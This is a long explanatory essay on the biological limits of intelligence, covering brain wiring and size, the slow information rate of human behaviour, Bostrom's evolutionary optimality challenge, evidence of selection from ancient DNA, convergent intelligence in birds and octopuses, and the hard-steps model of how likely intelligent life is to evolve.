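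Large brains save on wiring in other ways too. Across species, axons get thicker as brains get bigger, but not enough to keep signal delays constant, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Larger brains also have more specialised areas, with many short connections inside each area and few long ones between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues in Scientific American that biologists have mistaken this specialisation for a sign of intelligence, when it may largely be a way to cope with the wiring problem. Even with these savings, white matter rises from 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets to 35% in humans. Hofman calculates that white matter would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

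There is some evidence that long connections matter for intelligence. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with more direct paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQ scores. In the same year a group including Edward Bullmore found that, among 29 healthy people, those with faster and more direct communication between brain areas had better working memory. Both results are correlations, and the second sample was small. If the link is causal, a large brain that saved space by cutting its long connections would lose some of the benefit of its extra neurons.

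### How large a brain could usefully become

Hofman estimates that a brain built like ours would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size. He bases this on how the parts of the brain grow as brain size increases across monkeys, apes and humans. White matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, so the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share. In the model, the parts beneath the cortex, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, also grow until the brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrink. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres nothing would be left of them, and an animal could not live without a brain stem, which controls breathing and heartbeat.

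Hofman's calculation is about volume and does not include intelligence, so he has to assume that a brain becomes less capable once the parts beneath the cortex begin to shrink. He also assumes that trends among living primates would continue in brains more than twice as large as any of theirs, and that the basic design would stay the same. He says that new structures or further specialisation could change the outcome. Brain designs do differ between groups of animals. Large rodents, for example, have loosely packed neurons.

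Hofman describes two other models that give similar sizes. In 1984 John Prothero and John Sundsten considered the folds of the cortex, which connect to the rest of the brain through the white matter beneath them. They calculated that the total area available for these connections would be greatest at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres. In 1995 Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a brain like ours could process in a given time, and found an optimum at about twice the present volume. The human brain's processing capacity was 20 to 30% below the maximum, so the best brain of this kind would process only about 1.25 to 1.4 times as much as ours. This small gain from doubling the volume helps to explain how Hofman can write that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence" while leaving room for a much larger brain.

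Hofman doubts that heat or blood supply would stop brain growth first. The brain gives off about 15 watts inside a well-insulated skull. Blood carries away heat that would otherwise have to escape through the surface of the head, so a larger brain could stay cool with faster blood flow or cooler blood. Blood vessels take up only about 4% of the brain, and the heart and arteries could evolve to deliver more blood at higher pressure. Hofman cites Cochrane and colleagues and concludes that heat and energy supply alone would probably not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. The figure of ten comes from an analysis on Cochrane's website and assumes that the body evolves along with the brain, because today's human heart could not supply a brain that large.

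### Ten bits a second

Slow axons and low firing rates may not explain why people act so slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The estimate draws on existing studies of tasks such as typing, speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

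A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, compared with almost 5 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. This count includes only what affects the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing, because the text stays the same.

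The senses take in far more information than people act on. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats Zheng and Meister's figure of about 270 bits a second for each. That makes about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than a hundred million times the rate at which people act. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the total counts every cone in full, and neighbouring cones often send nearly the same signal. Removing the repetition would narrow the gap, but closing it would require removing nearly all of the total.

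Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. His objection therefore restricts the estimate to deliberate action, and does not explain why the rate for such action is so low.

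The speed of single neurons does not explain the bottleneck either. A spike carries about 2 bits, so one neuron firing five times a second could in principle carry 10 bits a second, and the brain has 86 billion neurons. Zheng and Meister think they understand why the sensory and motor parts of the brain need so many cells, but not why the parts that choose what to do need them. They suggest that 10 bits a second was enough for our ancestors because their surroundings changed slowly. According to Caltech's press release *Thinking Slowly*, they also expect that a direct link between a brain and a computer would run no faster. Nobody knows what causes the bottleneck, so it is unclear whether faster neurons would remove it.

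The rate is also a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose Anna is playing chess and has 32 legal moves. Choosing one conveys at most 5 bits. If she thinks for five minutes, her rate is less than 0.02 bits a second, but she may find a much better move than if she had played at once. A more intelligent player would choose better moves, even at the same rate.

### Limited time, computation and communication

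Limits on the whole person may shape human thinking as much as limits on the cell. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names three. People have less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime from which to learn. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity for computation, and people cannot copy the contents of one brain directly into another.

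Griffiths uses these limits to explain what is distinctive about human intelligence. A person would not survive long enough to see thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one, so people have to learn from a few examples. This requires inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some conclusions before much evidence is in. Limited computation makes it useful to break a problem into parts. Every position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but finding the shortest solution means consulting an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and start with a smaller goal, such as completing one side. Because people cannot copy their knowledge directly, they rely on language, teaching and institutions to pass it on.

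Griffiths accepts that other animals live under the same three limits, so the limits cannot by themselves explain why humans think as they do. They better explain why an already capable mind would find these habits useful. If his argument is right, easing a limit could also change how a mind thinks, as well as how much it can do. With enough computation, a mind could plan all the way to its final goal and would not need smaller goals along the way. He points out that machines already learn from far more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime.

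### Diminishing returns

Laughlin expects brains to face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit comparable to the speed of light: "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." The wiring example and Cochrane's model both fit this description. A somewhat larger brain with somewhat faster axons looks possible, but each improvement takes more space and energy than the one before. This counts against the returns premise as it applies to neurons. Adding brain tissue alone probably wouldn't make people much more intelligent.

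The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth sees another sign that neurons have little room for improvement. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but he says that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same solution, it may be close to the best available. But all of these circuits are made of neurons, so the comparison shows at most that evolution has found a good way to use neurons. The developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert points out that evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old and cannot start again with different ones.

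The calculations in this section depend on the parts neurons are made of. Larger brains need thicker axons because thicker axons carry signals faster. Thin axons fire by accident because a single protein can let in enough charge to start a spike. Light in a glass fibre would cross 15 cm in less than a nanosecond, so making the fibre 26% longer would add a delay too small to matter to a brain. Laughlin's trade-off between noise, energy and information also applies to computer chips, so a mind made of other materials would have limits too. Those limits need not occur at the same size or speed as the limits of neurons, and in this respect the evidence favours the contingency premise.

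## Why natural selection did not go further

Natural selection had millions of years to ease the limits that bodies and cells place on intelligence. Perhaps it could not ease them, or perhaps extra intelligence led to too few extra surviving children to outweigh its disadvantages. Modern tools may get past limits that natural selection could not, but if easing those limits harmed our ancestors, it may harm us too.

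Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this thought into a test, which they named the evolutionary optimality challenge. It is a question to put to any proposed enhancement: if it is an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, revised the test and described three kinds of good answer:

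- Altered trade-offs: the trait cost our ancestors too much, but conditions have changed.
- Evolutionary incapacity: the trait would have helped our ancestors, but natural selection could not produce it or has not had time to.
- Value discordance: people want the trait for reasons other than having more surviving children.

A good answer removes one reason for pessimism, although the enhancement may still fail for other reasons. If nobody can think of an answer, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution unless there is other evidence of safety, such as long use or animal trials. If the evidence suggests that none of the three answers applies, they consider that a strong reason to expect the enhancement to fail or backfire.

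### Conditions that have changed

Plentiful food and safe caesareans have loosened two old limits on brain size. A slow childhood is also less dangerous now that fewer children die before adulthood. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that a treatment to make the brain grow slightly more before birth, or for slightly longer in infancy, would pass the test. They cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability, well above the 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found. The lower figure does not affect their explanation of why brains stopped growing, but it reduces the expected gain from such a treatment.

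The demands on people's minds have also changed. Most of our ancestors never read or did written arithmetic, so there can have been little selection for either skill in particular. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve reading and formal mathematics, perhaps while weakening the sense of smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks. Deep concentration could likewise help an office worker today, though it might have kept a hunter-gatherer from noticing a predator.

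Genetic evidence on reading fits this account. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* used ancient DNA to track 104 genetic variants linked to dyslexia, and found no sign that selection had made them more or less common over the past 15,000 years. A test with so few variants could miss weak selection, but the result is what one would expect if reading hardly affected survival until recently.

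Changes in the demands people face since ancestral times explain much less about the limits of general reasoning. Our ancestors had to plan hunts, make tools and deal with one another, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that above-average general ability may have given them some advantage.

### What natural selection cannot reach

Some improvements need materials that living things cannot make. No animal could have evolved a silicon chip, so the lack of chips in our brains is no evidence that they would be useless. But Bostrom and colleagues add that this reasoning holds only if evolution could not have produced the same result by any means, not just by the method an engineer would use.

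If a chip improved people's memory for faces, we would still need to explain why evolution had not already done so. Neurons can already store faces, and some people remember them much better than others, so evolution could have improved this memory without a chip. The question would be easier to answer for an implant that sent signals across the brain through glass fibre, because no axon could come close to its speed.

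Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some larger set of changes would make it better. Selection favours a change only if it helps straight away, so it cannot pass through a worse design to reach a better one.

For example, suppose two mutations each make a brain slightly worse but together make it much better. Both stay rare, because people with only one have fewer children on average. If one person in a thousand carries each mutation, about one in a million has both by chance. Each of that person's children usually has a one in four chance of inheriting both, so the person would need twice as many children as average to keep the combination from dying out. A genetic engineer who knew about both mutations could introduce them together.

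Nobody has identified such a pair for intelligence. Local optima are a plausible reason why brains still use ion channels, since replacing them would mean changing many parts at once. They are a poor explanation for brain size, which can change in small steps and did so throughout human evolution.

### How fast a useful variant spreads

A useful variant may also have appeared too recently to have spread. The time it needs follows from a short calculation. Let p be the variant's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. The odds of the variant are then p/(1 − p). If each copy increases the number of surviving children by a small fraction s, the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. The number of generations needed to get from frequency p₀ to frequency p₁ is therefore approximately

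t = (1/s) ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

At a frequency of 0.01% the odds are 1 to 9,999, and at 50% they are 1 to 1. So the odds have to grow 9,999-fold, and the natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21. With an advantage of 0.1%, s is 0.001, so t is 9.21 / 0.001, or about 9,200 generations. At 29 years a generation, that is about 267,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed.

Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure of 9,200 generations, but they attach it to a recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies. This appears to be a slip, since the figure fits a variant that helps with every copy. When a variant has a frequency of 0.01%, only one person in 100 million has two copies, so a recessive advantage almost never has any effect. Its frequency rises by about sp²(1 − p) in each generation instead of sp(1 − p), which adds two terms to the formula:

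t = (1/s) {ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))] + 1/p₀ − 1/p₁}

Since 1/p₀ is 10,000, the answer is about 10 million generations, or 290 million years. In practice, chance would eliminate the variant or make it common long before then. The correction strengthens the paper's point that evolution can be very slow.

These figures suggest that lack of time may explain why a single new mutation for higher intelligence has not become common. It is a weaker explanation for why people are not more intelligent overall, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants, many of which are already common. If 1,000 variants have equal effects on a trait and each rises in frequency from 50% to 51%, the average for the trait rises by about 0.9 of a standard deviation. With the same 0.1% advantage for each copy, this takes only about 40 generations, or 1,200 years.

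### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can now look for such shifts directly. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Because migration and chance change the frequency of variants far more than selection does, the researchers tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict each variant's frequency, after accounting for how closely everyone in the sample was related. They estimated that only about 2% of the changes in frequency came from selection in a steady direction.

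They then calculated polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Over 10,000 years, the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, based on the variation among people today. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Nearly all of these increases happened before about 2,000 years ago. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the geneticist David Reich, who co-wrote the study, said that the intelligence-test score rose at about twice its usual rate between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago.

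Undetected migration could produce a false result, so the team repeated the schooling test with effects measured in East Asia, where migration followed a different pattern. They still found the rise, and they found a weaker one when they used studies that compare members of the same family.

The paper warns against reading these results as a history of intelligence. The scores predict how people do in modern industrial societies, and for most of the period there were no schools or tests. Many of the same variants also lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and raised the test-score predictor as a side effect. Variants that affect schooling through cognitive ability became more common, but so did those that affect it in other ways, with no significant difference between the two groups. Variants for larger brains showed no trend.

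Other work partly supports this. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 ancient people from the same part of the world, while a score for language ability stayed flat. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* cautions that genetic studies of intelligence partly measure how people perform in Western education. Estimates of the amount of selection also differ widely. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) found 31 clear signals across five world regions, compared with the 479 that Akbari and colleagues found in one. Akbari and colleagues used a different method and had over twice as many ancient and modern people, so the counts are not directly comparable.

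If the score is even a rough guide to ability, lack of time cannot be the main reason general intelligence did not rise further. The score rose by 0.74 standard deviations in about 345 generations. At that rate, it would have risen by about 20 standard deviations over 9,200 generations, which cannot have happened. For most of human history, selection for these variants must have been much weaker, or their other effects must have cancelled out the benefit.

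### Trade-offs between mental abilities

One possible cost of improving a mental ability is that another gets worse. More of the same ability can also be harmful. Suppose Omar is sitting an exam with more questions than he can finish, and it takes him a minute to read each new one. Working on a question for one minute earns him 4 marks, two minutes 7, three minutes 8 and four minutes 8.5. Counting the minute of reading, his marks per minute are:

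| Minutes of work on each question | Marks per question | Marks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Omar gets his best mark if he moves on after two minutes. A treatment that made him more persistent would raise his mark if he usually gave up after one minute, but lower it if he already stopped after two. In many tasks, including looking for food and deciding when to stop gathering information, persistence helps only up to a point. This may explain why, in one trial, the stimulant modafinil helped only people with lower IQ scores.

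A better memory seems to have drawbacks as well. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii whose memory had no limit that Luria could find. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising people because he remembered each face as a series of changing expressions. His is a single unusual case, but people with a large working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, also often miss their own name when someone says it in a conversation they are ignoring. Bostrom and colleagues mention that mice genetically engineered to remember better were also more sensitive to pain.

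When two abilities share a fixed supply of brain tissue, diminishing returns mean that a large shift of tissue towards one can harm the other more than it helps the first. Suppose that performance in each ability is the square root of the tissue it gets, and that 100 units are split equally. Each ability then scores 7.1. Moving 25 units from one to the other raises the favoured ability by 1.6 and lowers the other by 2.1. This is a net loss if both abilities matter equally, but somebody who no longer has to watch for predators might gladly accept it.

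People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904 and later studies have also found. This counts against strong trade-offs, because if mental abilities competed closely for the same resources, people who did well on one kind of test would tend to do badly on others. Trade-offs could still exist within each brain. People with more money tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same pound on both. Similarly, some people may have brains that work better overall, perhaps because they carry fewer harmful mutations.

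### Harmful mutations

Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most do nothing noticeable, but some do damage, and selection takes many generations to remove them. Suppose one in every 100,000 copies of a gene is newly damaged each generation, and each damaged copy reduces the number of surviving children by 1%. The share of damaged copies settles at 0.00001/0.01, or 0.1%, where selection removes them as fast as new ones arise. Thousands of genes are active in the brain, so everyone is likely to have some damaged copies.

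This balance between mutation and selection could help to explain why large genetic differences in cognitive ability remain. People with higher ability tend to be healthier and live longer, so one might expect selection to have removed most of these differences. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) tested whether rare variants that alter proteins were responsible, and reported no link between the total number a person carried and cognitive ability in childhood or old age.

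Counting every rare variant equally may have hidden the effect of the few that do serious damage. A later study of 76,783 adults in UK Biobank found lower general cognitive scores in people who carried damaging variants in genes whose loss is usually harmful. Rare variants in the protein-coding parts of the genome seem to explain about 1% of the variance in adults' cognitive performance. At that level, someone whose burden of these variants is one standard deviation below average would score about 1.5 IQ points higher. Rare variants elsewhere in the genome could add to this, but the evidence so far does not suggest that harmful mutations are the main limit on intelligence.

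### What people value and selection does not

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and people often want other things. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence that selection in Iceland during the last century reduced the genetic predictor of years of schooling, because people with variants for more schooling had fewer children. Many people would still choose more education and would not consider a smaller family a harm.

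Bostrom and colleagues set a condition here too. To justify a pill that improves long-term memory, for example, one has to find a plausible way in which better memory would have reduced the number of surviving children, and then decide whether that effect is acceptable. Saying that people value memory more than natural selection does is not enough. If nobody can find such an effect, the pill could still cause a slow decline in health that a short trial would miss.

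This answer works best for abilities far beyond what everyday life required. Being able to prove a difficult theorem probably did little to help a hunter-gatherer have or raise children. The answer works less well for reasoning in general, which people find useful and which also helps them survive and reproduce.

### The case that brains are already close to their best

Gerhard Roth sees similar circuits in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, which makes the challenge harder to answer. The ancestors of these animals separated hundreds of millions of years ago, so evolution has had many chances to produce a better arrangement. Anyone who proposes to rewire such a circuit therefore needs an unusually good explanation of why evolution did not produce the new one. The similarity is a weaker reason to doubt a change in the number of neurons, because that number differs enormously among these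 animals.

The record of medicine is another reason for caution. Treatments meant only to repair the body often turn out to be useless or harmful, even after large trials, and improving a healthy brain seems harder than repairing a damaged one.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge gives evolution too much credit, because it assumes that natural selection produces nearly optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it does not assume this, and that overrating evolution would only make the challenge too strict. An enhancement that passed anyway would look even more promising. Their reply does not rule out that an enhancement could pass because of a false explanation, since plausible stories about our ancestors are easy to invent and hard to check.

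### Which limits pass the test

| Limit | Likely reason it persisted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply and the birth canal | Conditions have changed | Pass, but extra size may add little ability |
| Reading and formal mathematics | Demands are new | Pass |
| Concentration | Ancestors needed to stay alert | Pass where alertness matters less |
| Signal speed | Living tissue cannot do much better | Pass for other materials, not for altered neurons |
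| Harmful mutations | New ones keep arising | Pass, with a small known effect |
| Memory | Unclear, with signs of hidden costs | Not yet |
| Basic circuits | May be close to the best for neurons | Fail |
| General reasoning | Disputed | Not yet |

General reasoning matters most to the overall argument, and there are at least two plausible reasons why natural selection did not raise it further. If extra reasoning ability brought our ancestors few extra children, raising it need not cause any hidden harm and would pass the test. If the genetic variants that raise it also do damage, whether it passes depends on what the damage is.

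The ancient DNA suggests one possible drawback of higher intelligence. The variants that predict higher test scores overlap with variants that predict less body fat, and fat may have kept hunter-gatherers alive when food ran short. If better reasoning came with smaller fat reserves, well-fed people could now tolerate that, and a machine would not face the trade-off at all. Psychosis does not look like the drawback, since Akbari and colleagues found that predicted risks of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell over the same 10,000 years. Nobody has yet shown that there was a drawback, or what it was.

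## Whether human intelligence was a likely outcome of evolution

Whatever stopped intelligence from rising further, natural selection brought it to the human level at least once. How strongly this supports the attainability premise depends on how likely that result was.

### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. Many kinds of animal body existed then, but only a few have descendants today. Gould saw no obvious way in which the survivors were better than those that died out, and suggested that mass extinctions had worked like lotteries. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* gives the example of *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal. If it had died out, there might have been no vertebrates. *Convergence and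 parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes Gould's conclusion about a million such replays: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls evolution "remarkably predictable" because separate lineages keep evolving similar designs, which biologists call convergence. Octopuses evolved camera-like eyes independently of mammals, and birds, bats and insects each evolved flight. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* reports that he compares evolution to a drop of water that runs downhill by the easiest path and always ends up in the sea. He thinks Earth has a finite set of niches, each with a limited number of engineering solutions.

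Both men could be largely right, because the answer depends on how far back the replay starts and how closely the result has to match what actually evolved. A replay from the Cambrian might well contain no apes, or even no animals with backbones, and still produce something that plans ahead and makes tools. That would be enough for the argument about greater-than-human minds, which doesn't depend on human bodies evolving.

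### Crows, parrots and octopuses

Intelligent animals only distantly related to us are the best evidence for intelligence evolving convergently. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that ravens plan for the future and that crows count and use tools. It also cites the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who considers a bird with a 10-gram brain about as capable as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like creature that lived about 320 million years ago. Either it already had the circuits that both groups use for complex thought, or each group evolved them separately.

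Biologists argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge had circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. He concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different areas, which suggested that they evolved separately.

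Two studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. Fernando García-Moreno and his team tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos by recording which genes were active in each cell. The mature circuits looked very similar, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues mapped the cell types in the same part of the bird brain and compared them with those of lizards and mice. They also found similar circuits made from different types of neuron.

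Birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately, but with some inherited cell types and DNA in common. The cells that quieten other neurons are much the same in both groups, and Ikerbasque, a Basque research foundation, reports that a few types of excitatory cell also match. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that guide the development of these regions. Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

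Octopuses are a more extreme case, because their last common ancestor with people was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*). Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. It therefore seems unlikely that evolving a crow's or an octopus's abilities from a simple nervous system needed extraordinary luck.

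But no other living animal has developed science or industry. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-like intelligence must be very unlikely, since only one of roughly 50 billion species has evolved it. Carl Sagan replied that many different routes might lead there, so the chance that one would succeed could be high even if each was unlikely. Counting species does not settle this, because the first species with technology may prevent others from following it. Humans have already driven many animals to extinction and occupy the niche that a second tool-making species would need.

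### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use timing alone to estimate how likely intelligent life was to evolve. It took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion. It is surprising that these figures are so close, since the evolution of intelligence has nothing directly to do with how stars burn out. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually took much less time than the Sun's lifetime, it should have appeared much earlier. He thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts. If so, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before their star burns out.

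Carter suggested that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the time available. Suppose that each step, once it becomes possible, has a constant small chance λ of happening per unit of time. Over a time t much shorter than the average wait, which is 1/λ, the chance that it happens is about λt. The chance of completing n such steps in order by time t is then approximately

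P(t) = λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ / n!

If the planet is habitable for a total time T, the share of successful planets that finish by time t is

P(t) / P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ

Because the λs cancel out, the timing on planets where every step succeeds depends on the number of hard steps but hardly at all on how hard they were. A hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so on these planets the n steps fall at random across the period T. They divide T into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

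The economist Robin Hanson explains this with locks. In a simple version, Nadia has one hour to open two locks in turn by guessing. The first takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100, so her chance of opening both is about 0.1 × 0.01 / 2, or one in 2,000. If a huge number of people try, those who succeed will on average spend about 20 minutes on each lock and have 20 minutes left. Their times don't show that the second lock is ten times harder, because everyone who took much longer ran out of time.

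Climate models suggest that complex life on Earth has roughly another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. If the habitable period, T, is 5.2 billion years, T/(n + 1) equals 1 billion when the number of hard steps, n, is 4.2, so the best guess is about four hard steps. Carter originally assumed that the Earth would be habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two. He revised his estimate upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

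These numbers are rough estimates. Earth has 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of 5.5 billion. If intelligence required seven hard steps, they would finish as early as they did here on 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that completed them in time. The timing therefore cannot rule out seven hard steps, but it makes hundreds very unlikely.

### How hard the steps were

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reversed Carter's argument. They fixed the number of steps and used dates from the fossil record to estimate how long each would usually take. Their candidate steps were the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language.

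Since nobody knows roughly how long these steps should take, they gave equal weight to every power of ten, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then used Bayes' rule to update those weights on the dates, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all the steps succeeded. The table shows how much weight they gave to the possibility that intelligence has a reasonable chance of evolving on a planet like Earth.

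| Steps included | Chance above 1 in 100, before using the dates | Chance above 1 in 100, after | Chance above 1 in a trillion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The dates mainly rule out fast steps. If complex cells usually evolved within a million years, they would not have taken about 2 billion. But the dates cannot distinguish a step that usually takes a trillion years from one that takes a million times longer. The extremely low odds of intelligence therefore come largely from allowing waits as long as 10¹⁹ years. If no step could take more than about 16 billion years on average, half the weight in the three-step case would fall on intelligence having more than a 1% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit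 unrealistic because a step that needs a particular combination of rare changes could take almost any length of time, which may be true, though the fossil record does not show it.

A second independent origin would be much better evidence. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot have been extremely unlikely. If scientists found life on Earth that had no common ancestor with the rest, then the origin of life could not have been extremely unlikely either.

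In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether any of the steps was hard. Carter had said it was difficult to think of a reason for intelligence to be delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen could have delayed it. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the past 400 million years or so, which means people could not have lived on Earth for about 91% of its history.

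They also argue that a step that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily unlikely. The first organisms to take it may have filled the available niche or changed the environment so that others could not follow. The step may also have happened at other times without leaving a trace. Plants and most algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Scientists long thought this event was unique, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, scientists would probably never have discovered it.

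The five steps that writers propose most often are fairly evenly spaced, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Mills and colleagues accept that this makes the hard-steps model more plausible, but the support is weak because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five steps in 5.6 billion years, a typical gap would differ from the mean by about 0.8 billion years, while the actual gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. A series of environmental changes could produce this spacing just as well.

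A lack of oxygen can explain why intelligence did not evolve earlier, but not how likely it was to evolve once there was enough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen or for animals on land. They still found a probability of more than 60% that the odds were below one in a trillion, although this again depends on the very long waits they allowed. The oxygen explanation also works only if photosynthesis and a breathable atmosphere were likely. If telescopes eventually find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets, at least the early steps cannot be very hard.

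### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. Chalmers reasons similarly, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, so capable engineers will probably find some way to do it. In the second, engineers can simulate evolution on computers until it produces intelligence.

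Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, but human existence is not straightforward evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would live on a planet where it had. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with intelligence contain observers.

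Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. You know only that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. You would have found yourself existing either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers, so tails becomes 100 times as likely as heads.

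There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily than if it rarely evolved, so the self-indication assumption strongly supports Moravec and Chalmers. However, the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they exist, and many people reject it for this reason. Under the self-sampling assumption, human existence alone is not evidence either way, so we need other evidence to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

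Crows and octopuses provide some of that evidence. People would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. Their brains may also be difficult to extend to the human level, just as a chess program can't easily be turned into a general reasoner. In slides for MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Shulman therefore left open the possibility that the step from a chimpanzee's or a crow's abilities to a person's was the hard one.

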